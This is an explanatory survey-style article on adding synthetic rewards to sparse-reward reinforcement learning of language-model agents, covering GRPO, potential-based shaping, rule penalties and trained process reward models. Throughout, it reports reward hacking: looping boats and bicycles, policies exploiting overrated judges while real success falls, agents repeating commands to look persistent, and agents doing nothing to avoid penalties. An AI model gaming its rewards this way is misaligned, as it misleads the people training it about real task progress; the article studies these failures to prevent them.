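# Synthetic feedback for language-model agents when rewards are sparse: hand-written rules and learned judges

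## Why sparse rewards slow the training of agents

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps in an environment such as a website, a code repository or a text game. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries a task, something scores the result, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. On long tasks the agent usually gets a score only once, at the end, and on hard ones that score is almost always zero. Synthetic feedback is any extra score that developers add to make up for these sparse rewards, either by writing rules or by having another model judge the agent's work.

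For example, an agent that repairs a bug in a software library starts with a bug report and a copy of the code. At each step it writes some reasoning and sends one action to the environment, such as opening a file, running a program or editing a line, and the environment returns the output. A complete run, from the first step to the submitted repair, is an attempt, also called a trajectory or rollout. A hidden test suite then runs on the repaired code, and the attempt earns an outcome reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The test suite is a verifier, a program that checks a result against the facts. The model in training is the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far, and training shifts those probabilities.

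A reward like this one is sparse: it is zero or absent for nearly all steps and, on hard tasks, for nearly all attempts. A dense reward also scores intermediate steps or partial success. The difference matters more for agents than for models that answer a question in one go, because agents' attempts are so long. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on bug repair in *When Every Rollout Fails* and counted about 84 steps per attempt for one model. Zhang's survey of the field, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), puts the usual range at 10 to more than 100 steps.

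### Groups in which every attempt fails

A common algorithm for this kind of training is GRPO, short for group-relative policy optimization. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same task, often eight or sixteen, and each attempt gets an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{S}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group and $S$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The algorithm then raises the probability of the actions in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in attempts with a negative advantage. The standard version also has a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference policy. This penalty can have a small weight; *DeepSeek-R1*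 (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 0.001.

If one repair in eight passes the tests, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful repair has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If four in eight pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a lone success more weight in the update, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

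Now suppose all eight repairs fail. Every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and so is every advantage. The KL penalty may still tug the policy toward its reference, but the rewards produce no update at all. (Eight passes produce none either, though in that case there is less left to learn.)

The share of groups with no successful attempt depends on how many steps the task takes and how reliable each step is. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps, all of which must go right, and each goes right with probability 0.8 independently of the others. An attempt succeeds with probability $0.8^{20}$, about 1.2%, and about 91% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. If the probability per step rises to 0.9, about 12% of attempts succeed and about 35% of groups contain no success. With 40 steps at the same probability, those figures are about 1.5% and 89%.

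This arithmetic is too pessimistic in ignoring that real agents can notice a mistake and undo it, but too optimistic in treating all tasks as equally hard. Hou and colleagues sorted 3,200 repair tasks into easy ones, which their starting model solved in a single try, medium ones, which only a stronger model solved in a single try, and hard ones, which neither did. On a fresh run, the starting model solved 99.4% of the 342 easy tasks, 0.5% of the 1,087 medium ones and 0.2% of the 1,771 hard ones. The average is about 11%, close to the 12% of the second toy case, but nearly all the successes come from tasks that the model solves nearly every time. If those rates held during training, about 87% of groups of eight would contain no success, and most of the rest would contain no failure.

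Groups that produce no update do some harm besides wasting computation. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that in its agent training, about 40% of the attempts in each batch had an advantage of zero. The training loss is averaged over the whole batch, so these attempts shrink the update. If half the attempts have zero advantage, the update is half as large as it would be without them. Ending some attempts midway cut the share to about 28% and made the measured update 1.16 times as large. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that the larger the share of problems with no correct attempt, the worse a model did on tests relative to a rival method, with a correlation of −0.86. This is weak evidence that the failed problems caused the worse results, since a weaker model will also fail more problems outright.

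An agent can still learn from outcome rewards alone. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, plain GRPO raised the starting model's success rate from 11.2% to 15.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, and from 0.2% to 6.4% on the hard training tasks. Some of the gain on the hard tasks must have grown from a few lucky attempts or carried over from easier tasks, but the experiment does not separate the two.

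### How the cost grows with the length of the task

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast the problem gets worse as tasks get longer. It considers a task with $n$ subproblems, where the outcome reward is 1 only if the policy solves all $n$. The policy solves each subproblem with probability $p$ once it has solved the ones that subproblem depends on. Each attempt gives the training algorithm a noisy estimate of the direction in which to move the policy. The paper proves that, with outcome rewards, the signal-to-noise ratio of this estimate (its average divided by its spread) shrinks in proportion to $p^{n/2}$.

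If a task has $n$ subproblems and an agent solves each with probability $p$, only a share $p^n$ of its attempts earns any reward. The average of the gradient estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to $p^n$, while its spread shrinks only as $p^{n/2}$, so the ratio of average to spread also falls as $p^{n/2}$. Averaging over $N$ attempts improves this ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so keeping it steady takes a number of attempts that grows as $1/p^n$. At $p = 0.8$, each extra subproblem raises the number of attempts needed by 25%, and ten extra subproblems multiply it by about nine. In a simulation of one long task, it took more than 12 million samples to see a single success.

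Progressive point matching, a remedy for sparse rewards, rewards an attempt for each intermediate result of a reference solution that it reaches. To test whether length matters in practice as it does in theory, researchers trained a small model on synthetic word problems of adjustable length. The untrained model solved 13% of problems at length 8 and 5.6% at lengths 16 and 24. Outcome rewards raised this to 68% at length 8, but only to 8.4% at length 16 and 9.1% at length 24. The denser reward, scored segment by segment, did slightly worse at length 8 (65%) but much better at lengths 16 (42%) and 24 (19%).

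The same team also compared outcome rewards with the denser reward on mathematics problems that their base model had never solved in 16 tries. About 0.2% of the attempts were usable for training with outcome rewards, compared with about 95% with the denser reward. The model's success rate, measured with a larger reasoning budget, stayed at 0.4% after outcome-only training but rose to about 4% with the denser reward.

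These are puzzles and mathematics problems whose reference solutions can be split into points. Fu and colleagues say that agents that write code over long interactions still need to be tested. The theorem also assumes that the policy's success on one subproblem is independent of its success on the next, which will rarely be quite true of a real repair. But the exponential growth requires little more than a task in which many things must all go right. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes the same pattern across the field: a single final score becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and researchers respond by creating scores for the steps.

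### Which step deserves the credit

Even when an attempt produces an update, a second difficulty is working out which steps caused the result, which researchers call credit assignment. In one failed repair that Hou and colleagues recorded, an agent tried to fix a division by zero that occurs when the Python library Dask writes an empty array to the Zarr storage format. The agent reproduced the error, read the shared function that does the writing, and changed the chunk size from zero to one. Its repair passed 471 existing tests and one of the two tests specific to the bug. It failed the other because the shared function still tried to write empty blocks when other code called it directly. The reward was 0, the same as if the agent had done nothing.

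Every other attempt in that group failed too, so there was no update. Had one of them passed, GRPO would have made reproducing the error and reading the right function less likely, along with the bad edit, because it gives all the steps of an attempt the same advantage. Yet the first 20 steps had left a good repair within reach, which the final reward of 0 did not show. The researchers restored the state after step 20, before the first edit to the library's own code, and had a stronger model write the next stretch in three different ways. The original policy then finished the job three times from each. It passed the tests all three times after one stretch, once after another and never after the third.

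In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as heating or cleaning an object. Between 39% and 47% of attempts completed at least one subgoal but failed the task, and so scored zero. The team also examined actions that the policy repeated in identical states across attempts. At the worst point in training, more than 40% of these actions got a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another, depending on what happened later. The success rate fell from 77% on the shortest chores to 54% on the longest.

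When at least one attempt in a group succeeds, the failed attempts get a negative advantage, which still provides some learning signal. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the more than 73% of attempts that fall short of full success provide none. What GRPO discards is the difference between a near miss and a total failure. Conflicting positive and negative updates are also less of a problem than they seem. When successes are rare, even a good action gets more negative updates than positive ones, but each positive update is larger (+2.65 against −0.38 when one repair in eight passes). Over enough attempts, the updates add up in favour of an action that raises the chance of success, but the number of attempts needed grows as successes become rarer.

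Zhang defines the credit of a step as the expected difference in final reward between taking that step and taking a stated alternative, starting from the same restored state and following the same policy afterwards. The Dask experiment comes close to measuring this, but it required a saved copy of the environment and many extra runs. Without them, it may be impossible to tell even whether a step's credit is positive or negative. In Zhang's example, a hidden coin decides which of two actions the agent takes, and every recorded attempt succeeds. That record is equally consistent with the first action being better or worse on average than the second. A model that scores steps by reading the transcript is therefore predicting their credit, and its predictions need to be checked against real continuations.

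### Where the added feedback comes from

Developers can write heuristic rules that add or subtract reward when the agent reaches certain states or takes certain actions. For example, a rule might give the repair agent a small bonus when it first reproduces the bug. Developers can also train a judge, a model that scores the agent's work, and use its scores as reward. A judge trained to score single steps is called a process reward model. Instead of training a judge, they can prompt an existing language model to act as one, often with a rubric, a written list of criteria that it scores one by one.

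Hand-written rules take little compute to run, and anyone can inspect them. The detector that Wang and colleagues use in ALFWorld, for example, just registers visible changes, such as the agent picking up an object. But somebody has to write a new set of rules for each environment. People who train judges hope to capture distinctions that nobody could write down as a rule, and some of them start from the flaw in GRPO described above. *VeriGate* (2026) argues for scoring steps because GRPO does not distinguish between the steps of an attempt. A prompted judge needs no training data, so a developer can use it on a new kind of task immediately. Other developers prefer to rely on outcomes alone, as DeepSeek-AI did for reasoning tasks.

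Advocates of outcome rewards and advocates of judges disagree about how accurate judges are. A judge that reads the Dask repair has to recognize that it is incomplete, and the main measure is the false-positive rate, the share of bad work that a judge accepts as good. The two sides also disagree about computing. Scoring 84 steps uses computing that could have gone into more attempts, so the added feedback has to reduce the noise in the updates enough to justify its use. A third dispute is about exploitation, also called reward hacking or over-optimization, in which the policy may learn to raise the synthetic score without doing the task any better. The two sides disagree most about how often that happens and whether any defence keeps working through a long training run.

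## The case for hand-written rules

The simplest source of extra feedback is a program that checks for a specific condition. In the bug-repair example, a few lines of code can check whether the agent has run the test suite since its last edit. They return the same answer every time, and when a check fails, the developer can see why. The grader in *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, enforces 53 rules about such things as the order of events, the agent's permission to use a tool, and whether the details it submits match those the customer confirmed. For each failure, it lists the rule and the recorded evidence.

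Programs are also exact when they have access to the facts. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) trains a model to predict a program's intermediate states and scores each prediction by running the program. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged such steps correctly 72.6% of the time. Running the program scores 100% by definition, because its output determines the correct answer. But a program can compute a rule exactly and still reward the wrong thing, as two of the best-known failures in reinforcement learning show.

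### Rewards that an agent can collect forever

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because each lap earned a reward for the part that led toward the goal and no penalty for the part that led away.

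OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, and the researchers assumed a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

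DeepMind (2020) describes these targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward on the way to a goal, that changed which behaviour was best. That explains why the boat circled. But according to OpenAI, the agent trained on the game's score, which included nothing for finishing the race itself, so correcting the shaping reward would not have been enough to make it race.

### Rewarding the change in a score

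Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a developer can safely add. The developer first writes a potential, a function Φ that gives every state a score, such as minus the distance to the goal. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor, γ, is a number no greater than 1. The trainer multiplies a reward by γ once for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher score and loses the same amount when it returns.

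To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the bonuses over an attempt that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. If Φ is zero in the final state, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the attempt started. From a given start, every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

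The bicycle's problem can be reduced to a loop of three states, A, B and C, like an example by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move carries a penalty of 1. From C, the agent can either reach the goal, for a reward of 100, or return to A. A developer could add a fixed bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction, or could instead use potentials of 0 for A, 3 for B, 6 for C and 0 for the goal, with γ = 1.

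| Move | Task reward | Flat bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| B to C | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| C back to A | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| C to the goal | +99 | +3 | −6 |

With the flat bonus, a lap earns 6 and loses 3, so an agent with enough time does better by circling than by finishing. With the potential-based bonus, a lap earns 3 + 3 − 6 = 0 and still loses 3. Going straight to the goal is worth 97, the same as without a bonus.

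Even a poorly chosen Φ cannot make a worse policy optimal, though it can slow learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) repeats the condition that all terminal states must have a potential of zero when attempts have finite length. Without this condition, an agent could profit by ending its attempt in a high-potential state with the task undone. Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the developer knows more about the environment.

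*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, gives up the guarantee. It says exact shaping is rarely tractable in complex environments because the true potentials are unknown. However, the guarantee holds for any Φ, and the difficulty on the web is finding one that helps.

### What is left of the bonus under GRPO

GRPO compares attempts that start from the same state, usually with γ = 1. In that case, potential-based bonuses add the same constant, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to the total reward of every attempt in the group. Subtracting the group's mean removes this constant, and the constant doesn't affect the standard deviation. Eight failed repairs therefore still have equal rewards and produce no update. A bonus that meets the 1999 conditions has no effect if the algorithm compares only these totals.

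It can have an effect only if the algorithm credits individual steps, and the effect depends on how that credit is assigned. If each step gets credit for all the reward that follows it, the same cancellation makes the credit for step $t$ equal to the final outcome minus $\Phi(s_t)$. Because $\Phi(s_t)$ was fixed before the agent chose its action, on average it cannot favour one action over another. Subtracting it can make the updates less noisy, as any good baseline does, but gives them no direction when every attempt fails.

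The alternative is to credit each step with only its own bonus. Actions that raise Φ then become more likely even in a group of failures, as the developer wanted. But the guarantee no longer holds, because the policy learns to raise Φ whether or not doing so helps complete the task, so the quality of Φ now matters. *HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a controller for the software around a language model. It proves the constant shift for its own setting but sets Φ to zero in its experiments, rewarding only the final result.

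Even a small bonus can make training collapse once GRPO normalises it. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) rewarded agents for predicting what they would observe next, with a program checking each prediction. The bonus was 0.1 times the change in accuracy from one step to the next, so it could add at most 0.1 to an attempt's total. Success in ALFWorld, the game of household chores, was worth 10. All eleven runs that kept this bonus under GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing essentially no chores.

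The cause is the division by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, the tiny bonuses can be the main difference between attempts, and the division scales them up to full-sized advantages, whatever their coefficient. Cutting the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 left the advantages about as large as before. When Wang subtracted the mean but skipped the division, the success rate was 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO and 52.6% for the same change without any prediction bonus. The bonus no longer did harm, but it didn't help either. The 1999 theorem didn't cover this case because Φ depended on the policy's own predictions, but the division can inflate any small bonus that accounts for most of the variation in a group.

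### Penalties for bad moves

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) reward an agent for the outcome and use programs mainly to penalise bad moves along the way. They argue that developers have been using programs for the wrong job. When an agent phones a bank on someone's behalf, for example, a program can easily detect that it called outside business hours or skipped a required authentication, but can seldom detect that the call is going well. Outcome rewards do not teach the agent to follow rules on calling hours or authentication, because breaking them often makes success more likely.

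Their account of when extra feedback helps starts from the variance of reward within a group. Let the reward of an attempt be $R = O + \beta\Phi$, where $O$ is the outcome, Φ is now any score of the path the agent took, and β is its weight. Then

$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

If all attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, $O$ is constant and the first and last terms are zero. Any remaining learning signal comes from Var(Φ), so the extra score helps only if it differs between attempts. A bonus that meets the 1999 conditions has the same total in every attempt and contributes no variance, so Li and Shi cannot be quite right to present this as a way to pick the useful bonuses from among the safe ones. The scores that help in RLVP can change which policy is best, as a rule against phoning people at night is meant to do.

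Penalties readily create variance in rewards because an untrained agent makes bad moves in some attempts but not others. Suppose three of eight failed repairs include a command that deletes files. Under ordinary GRPO, a penalty of any size gives those three an advantage of −1.29 and the other five +0.77. If the agent gave up at once in any of those five, the penalty also reinforces giving up.

RLVP limits this by attaching the penalty to the tokens of the offending action instead of the whole attempt. A program checks the state and the proposed action, subtracts λ for a violation and adds β for meeting an obligation, such as reading a file before overwriting it. The algorithm normalises these scores and the outcomes separately before combining them. One general reason to do so, given in *GDPO* (2026), is that adding rewards before normalising them loses information. With a penalty of 1, an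 attempt that succeeds but breaks a rule has the same total as one that fails without breaking one, so GRPO treats them the same. Separate normalisation does not fix a bad bonus, however. When Wang tried it on the prediction bonus, two runs avoided collapse but finished at about 28% and 32%, below comparable runs without the bonus.

Li and Shi draw four rules from their experiments:

- Penalise specific bad actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
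- Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for doing the thing properly.
- Make sure that the agent sometimes does the proper thing early in training, if necessary by adding a few scripted demonstrations, and do not leave it to a learned judge to decide whether it did.

The clearest evidence concerns penalties used without any other reward. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and penalised proof steps that produced errors. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. They call this the inaction trap, because a policy can avoid errors by attempting nothing. Adding a reward for progress rescued one run out of three.

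Their main test on a public benchmark used TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing real shell commands in a container. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each kind of reward.

| Per attempt | Outcome and penalties | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions | about 13 | about 4 |
| Task success | 9.7% | 12.2% |

The agent clearly did not learn to do nothing. The difference in success is well within the noise, but both success rates are so close to zero that the test cannot show whether the penalties would hinder a more capable agent, as Li and Shi acknowledge. They also measured harm with the same kind of program checks they used in training, so the result shows that the agent learned to obey its rules, but it does not show what other damage the agent did.

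In another experiment, they replaced the rule with the model's own judgement. This critic caught every violation, and only about 6% of its alarms were false. Yet training with it left task success at zero and violations at 0.94 per attempt, compared with 0.38 for the rule. They call the rule decisive in every run, but three runs of a small model are thin support for that. Task success with the rule was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give.

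### When credit for progress helps

The same variance argument implies that credit for progress should work only if the agent sometimes gets partway. Li and Shi tested this on chains of file operations that a 4-billion-parameter model could rarely complete. With outcome rewards alone, 65% of training iterations produced no update. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that draws new attempts to replace groups whose attempts all earn the same reward, lowered that share to 54% but generated 5.6 times as many attempts as it used. Credit for verified progress lowered the share to 8% with no extra attempts.

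In theorem proving, Lean counts the goals that remain, and rewarding each reduction in that count brought the smaller model to 90% success in 4.4 iterations, compared with 7.0 when only the outcome was rewarded. The 30-billion-parameter model took 5.4 iterations instead of 8.5, and three of its five outcome-only runs broke down before the end. Under these settings, every run that did not break down reached full success with either reward, so the gain was in speed and reliability. An early single run had shown a 2.4-times speed-up, but Li and Shi found a slowdown when they repeated it.

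In software repair, however, credit for the fraction of hidden tests passed was useless because none of the larger model's 156 attempts passed any. Li and Shi then gave an 8-billion-parameter agent credit for good habits, such as running tests, and penalised bad ones, such as repeating a command that had just failed. The agent edited and tested several times as often but still repaired almost nothing.

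No reward can reinforce an action that the agent never takes. In one task, writing to a protected file silently did nothing unless the agent had first read an access list and requested permission. The model never read the list, even when its instructions included the rule, and every method based on rewards alone ended with a zero success rate. One scripted demonstration was enough to raise it to 100%. A developer can check for this problem by running the untrained policy a few times and seeing whether Φ varies.

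### Rules written by language models

Language models can now do much of the rule-writing for a new environment. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), language models write each task together with a program that checks the final state of the site. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour (2026) has a model draft many small Python checks and then searches for a compact set whose verdicts match the labels on a sample of outputs. Sometimes a few general rules are enough. Li and Shi replaced their hand-written rules for the file tasks with three general ones, based on error codes and on whether each tool observes, changes, verifies or ends something, and training was almost as efficient.

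Language models can also write the reward function itself. In Eureka and Text2Reward, two systems from before 2025, the model writes a dense reward as code. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the 1999 theorem does not cover such free-form rewards, so a bad one can change which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how first drafts of these rewards go wrong in small grid worlds. Most of the faulty drafts either rewarded the same thing repeatedly, much like the bicycle's reward, or were based on a misreading of the environment's interface. In one world the first drafts lowered success from 64% to 38%.

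To fix this, they showed the model its code, some training statistics and a description of likely faults, and asked it to revise the code. In a world where the agent must find a key and open a door, the success rate was 97.6% after revision, compared with 2.3% without any added reward. Much of the benefit seems to come from the description of faults, because revision gave no statistically reliable advantage in any of six comparisons when the first draft had the same guidance. The agents were small neural networks, not language models.

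*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a method called PRM4RL. GPT-4o splits a robot's task into subtasks and writes a Python function that measures overall progress. This function serves as Φ, so the robot's reward is the change in progress plus a bonus for success. On some long tasks the robot succeeded nearly every time, while rival methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. When the team rewarded progress itself at every step instead of the change in progress, the robot's total reward kept rising while its success rate first rose and then fell. A robot could collect this reward at every step by stopping just short of the goal, though the team does not say that this happened. They have not tried the method outside robotics.

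### Cases the author did not foresee

The main objection to rules is that they cover only what their author thought of. OpenAI's researchers did not think of the lagoon, and people who scored retrieval models by word overlap did not expect the models to exploit that measure. The objection applies to penalties too. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) train software agents partly on a judge's view of whether each stage of the work met its goal. They worried that an agent might rerun one test command several times to look persistent, so they wrote checks for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and other common tricks. These checks don't penalize an agent for using a trick that isn't on the list.

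Defenders of rules can reply that such a gap is easy to repair. A developer can read the attempt, find the line of code that gave reward for nothing and change it, which nobody can do with the weights of a judge. Developers can also limit the harm a gap does. The checks in Lean4AgenticRL only subtract reward, so an agent cannot earn anything by satisfying them. The stage scores and penalties apply only to groups in which no attempt succeeds or at least 75% do, and in all other groups the agent trains on the outcome alone. An incomplete list of penalties then does little harm as long as the test suite still determines success.

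Hand-written rules help most when somebody could write down the rule the agent is missing. Li and Shi also trained agents on airline customer service, where success depends on what the customer wants. General rules about checking before acting led the agent to avoid risky actions altogether, and training collapsed. Rules taken from the airline's own policy avoided the collapse but did not beat outcome rewards on average, because they specified which changes were allowed but not which one the customer had asked for. The model's own critique predicted these failures much better than the rules did, with an F1 score (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms) of 0.63 against 0.23, but using that critique as a training reward reduced the agent's success to zero.

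## The case for training a model to score each step

In ALFWorld's household chores, a rule can easily give the agent credit for picking up a mug. A rule that gives credit for looking in sensible places is much harder to write, because which places are sensible depends on the object, the room and where the agent has already looked. A model trained on thousands of attempts can learn that mugs are usually on shelves or in cabinets without anyone writing a rule for it. This is the main argument for process reward models. Training one requires a label for each step, and methods differ mainly in where those labels come from.

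### Labels from people and from continuations

Process reward models began in mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label the steps of solutions written by a language model, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labeling was so expensive that they could not test their choices about how to collect the data at full scale. An outcome reward model predicts only whether the final answer is right, so it needs just one label per solution, which a program can produce by checking the answer.

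Researchers soon replaced the human labels with sampled continuations. They label a step by having a model finish the solution several times from that point and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces the idea to Math-Shepherd in 2023. OmegaPRM, from *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), added a tree search to make the sampling more efficient.

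Two rules are common for turning the continuations into a label. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) uses the share that succeed. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) describe the other rule in *AgentPRM*: the label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. In the Dask repair, the policy had three tries at finishing the job after each of three stretches of work. It succeeded in all three tries after one stretch, in one try after another, and in none after the remaining one. The first rule labels those stretches 1, 0.33 and 0, and the second labels them 1, 1 and 0. With 16 continuations, even a step after which the agent succeeds only 5% of the time gets a label of 1 more than half the time under the second rule.

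Neither rule is easy to apply to agents. Developers cannot copy or reset a live web page, or take back a form the agent has submitted, as *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) points out. Many steps also have no clear right or wrong. In an example from Xi and colleagues, an agent that clicks the wrong link can press the back button. Judges for agents therefore tend to predict how likely the agent is to succeed after a step, not whether the step was correct. Researchers have built judges for web navigation, software engineering and data analysis, according to *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026).

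### Scoring steps by what happened next

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, gives a simple recipe called AgentPRM, which gets its labels from the agent's own attempts. First, the current policy makes thousands of attempts, several at each task, so that some situations recur. A program then groups the steps by state $s$, meaning everything that has happened so far, and action $a$. For each pair it averages the rewards that followed:

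$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k^{(j)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts that took action $a$ in state $s$, $t$ is the step at which they took it, $r_k^{(j)}$ is the reward of attempt $j$ at step $k$, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose four attempts at finding a mug start by going to the shelf, and three of them succeed. With γ = 1, the target for that action is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. With γ = 0.95 and successes 5, 10 and 20 steps later, the target is (0.77 + 0.60 + 0.36 + 0)/4, or about 0.43, so quick successes count for more. If five other attempts go to the fridge first and only one succeeds, the target for that action is 0.2 with γ = 1. These targets are noisy because an average over four attempts has a standard error of about 0.22, and most states late in a long attempt will have occurred only once.

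Next, the developer trains the judge, which is also a language model, to predict the target from the text of the state and action. If the judge predicts $q$, the loss is

$$-\left[\hat{Q}\log q + (1-\hat{Q})\log(1-q)\right]$$

This loss is called soft cross-entropy because it is the usual cross-entropy for yes-or-no questions, but with labels that can be fractions. For a target of 0.75, the loss is 0.65 if the judge predicts 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.56 if the judge predicts 0.75. Because the judge works from text, it can score states absent from its training data, and some of the noise in the targets averages out across similar states.

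Finally, the policy trains on the judge's scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{previous}}\right)$$

The states come from the recorded attempts, but the policy proposes new actions for them. The judge ranks these actions, and training makes the higher-ranked ones more likely. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the earlier policy that made the attempts, because the judge may be wrong about actions that the earlier policy would never have taken. The new policy then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats with a new judge.

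Like the bonuses that reward each step separately, these scores fall outside Ng and colleagues' guarantee, but they have a different justification. If each score were exactly the previous policy's chance of success after that action, choosing higher-scoring actions in every state could not make the policy worse. This standard result in reinforcement learning does not cover a judge whose scores are wrong.

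Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as both policy and judge. The starting policy, already fine-tuned on example attempts, succeeded in 64.9% of unfamiliar test games. Its success rate rose to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% after one, two and three rounds of training, and to 91.0% when the judge also picked the best of 16 candidate actions at every step during testing. GPT-4o, prompted but not trained for the game, reached 65.7%. The results show that a small agent can learn this game from a trained judge, though the third round's gain amounts to about three games out of 134 and may be luck. More importantly, the comparison includes no agent trained directly on outcomes, for example with GRPO, so it doesn't show that the judge was necessary.

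In the first round, success rose little for more than 500 training steps. Choudhury then reran it with the same judge and starting policy, but took half of the states from an expert agent's attempts. Success reached 82% instead of 73.9%. Prompting the agent to try different strategies while it proposed actions brought success to 84%. The judge was evidently good enough to support a much better policy, but the first round was limited by the narrow range of states and actions the policy tried.

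### Rising scores and falling success

In one run with a judge trained on 10,000 attempts, the success rate fell from 82% to 70% after about 400 training steps. The policy was learning to take actions that the judge overrated, so the judge's average score on validation data kept rising and would not have revealed the decline.

One way to look for this problem is to train several judges on different parts of the data and see whether their scores start to diverge. Choudhury tried this, and all the judges' scores rose together. The judges had all been trained on the same policy's attempts, so they may have had the same weaknesses.

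Training a new judge on fresh attempts helps more, because the new data includes the overrated actions along with their poor results. In the main experiment, success levelled off within each round and rose again with the next judge. Retraining is only a partial remedy, because it does not show when the old judge has become unreliable, and the gains had nearly stopped by the third round, which Choudhury attributes to the model's small size. AgentPRM also selects its final policy by results on validation tasks, so it still needs a way to measure real success.

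A judge trained on too little data can make the agent worse from the start. In another run with 10,000 attempts, success dropped from 64% to 32% before it recovered. Choudhury stabilized training by basing half the weight of the targets on how much each action improved a separate reference policy's chances of success. Success then rose steadily to 82%, but estimating those chances took 70,000 more attempts, so the change did not remove the need for more data.

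### Learning from demonstrations

InversePRM, a second method from Choudhury, needs no outcome rewards. It starts from 10,000 demonstrations by an expert, in this case an 8-billion-parameter model that succeeds in 91.0% of the test games. The judge learns to distinguish the expert's moves (labelled 1) from the agent's (labelled 0).

A plain classifier would only judge whether a move looks like the expert's. To get a score that takes later steps into account, InversePRM classifies each move by the difference

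$$Q(s,a) - \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action that the current policy would take there. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so this difference is the immediate reward implied by the judge's scores. Training raises it for the expert's moves and lowers it for the agent's. The policy then trains on $Q$ as in AgentPRM, and moves by all earlier versions of the agent stay in the data as negative examples.

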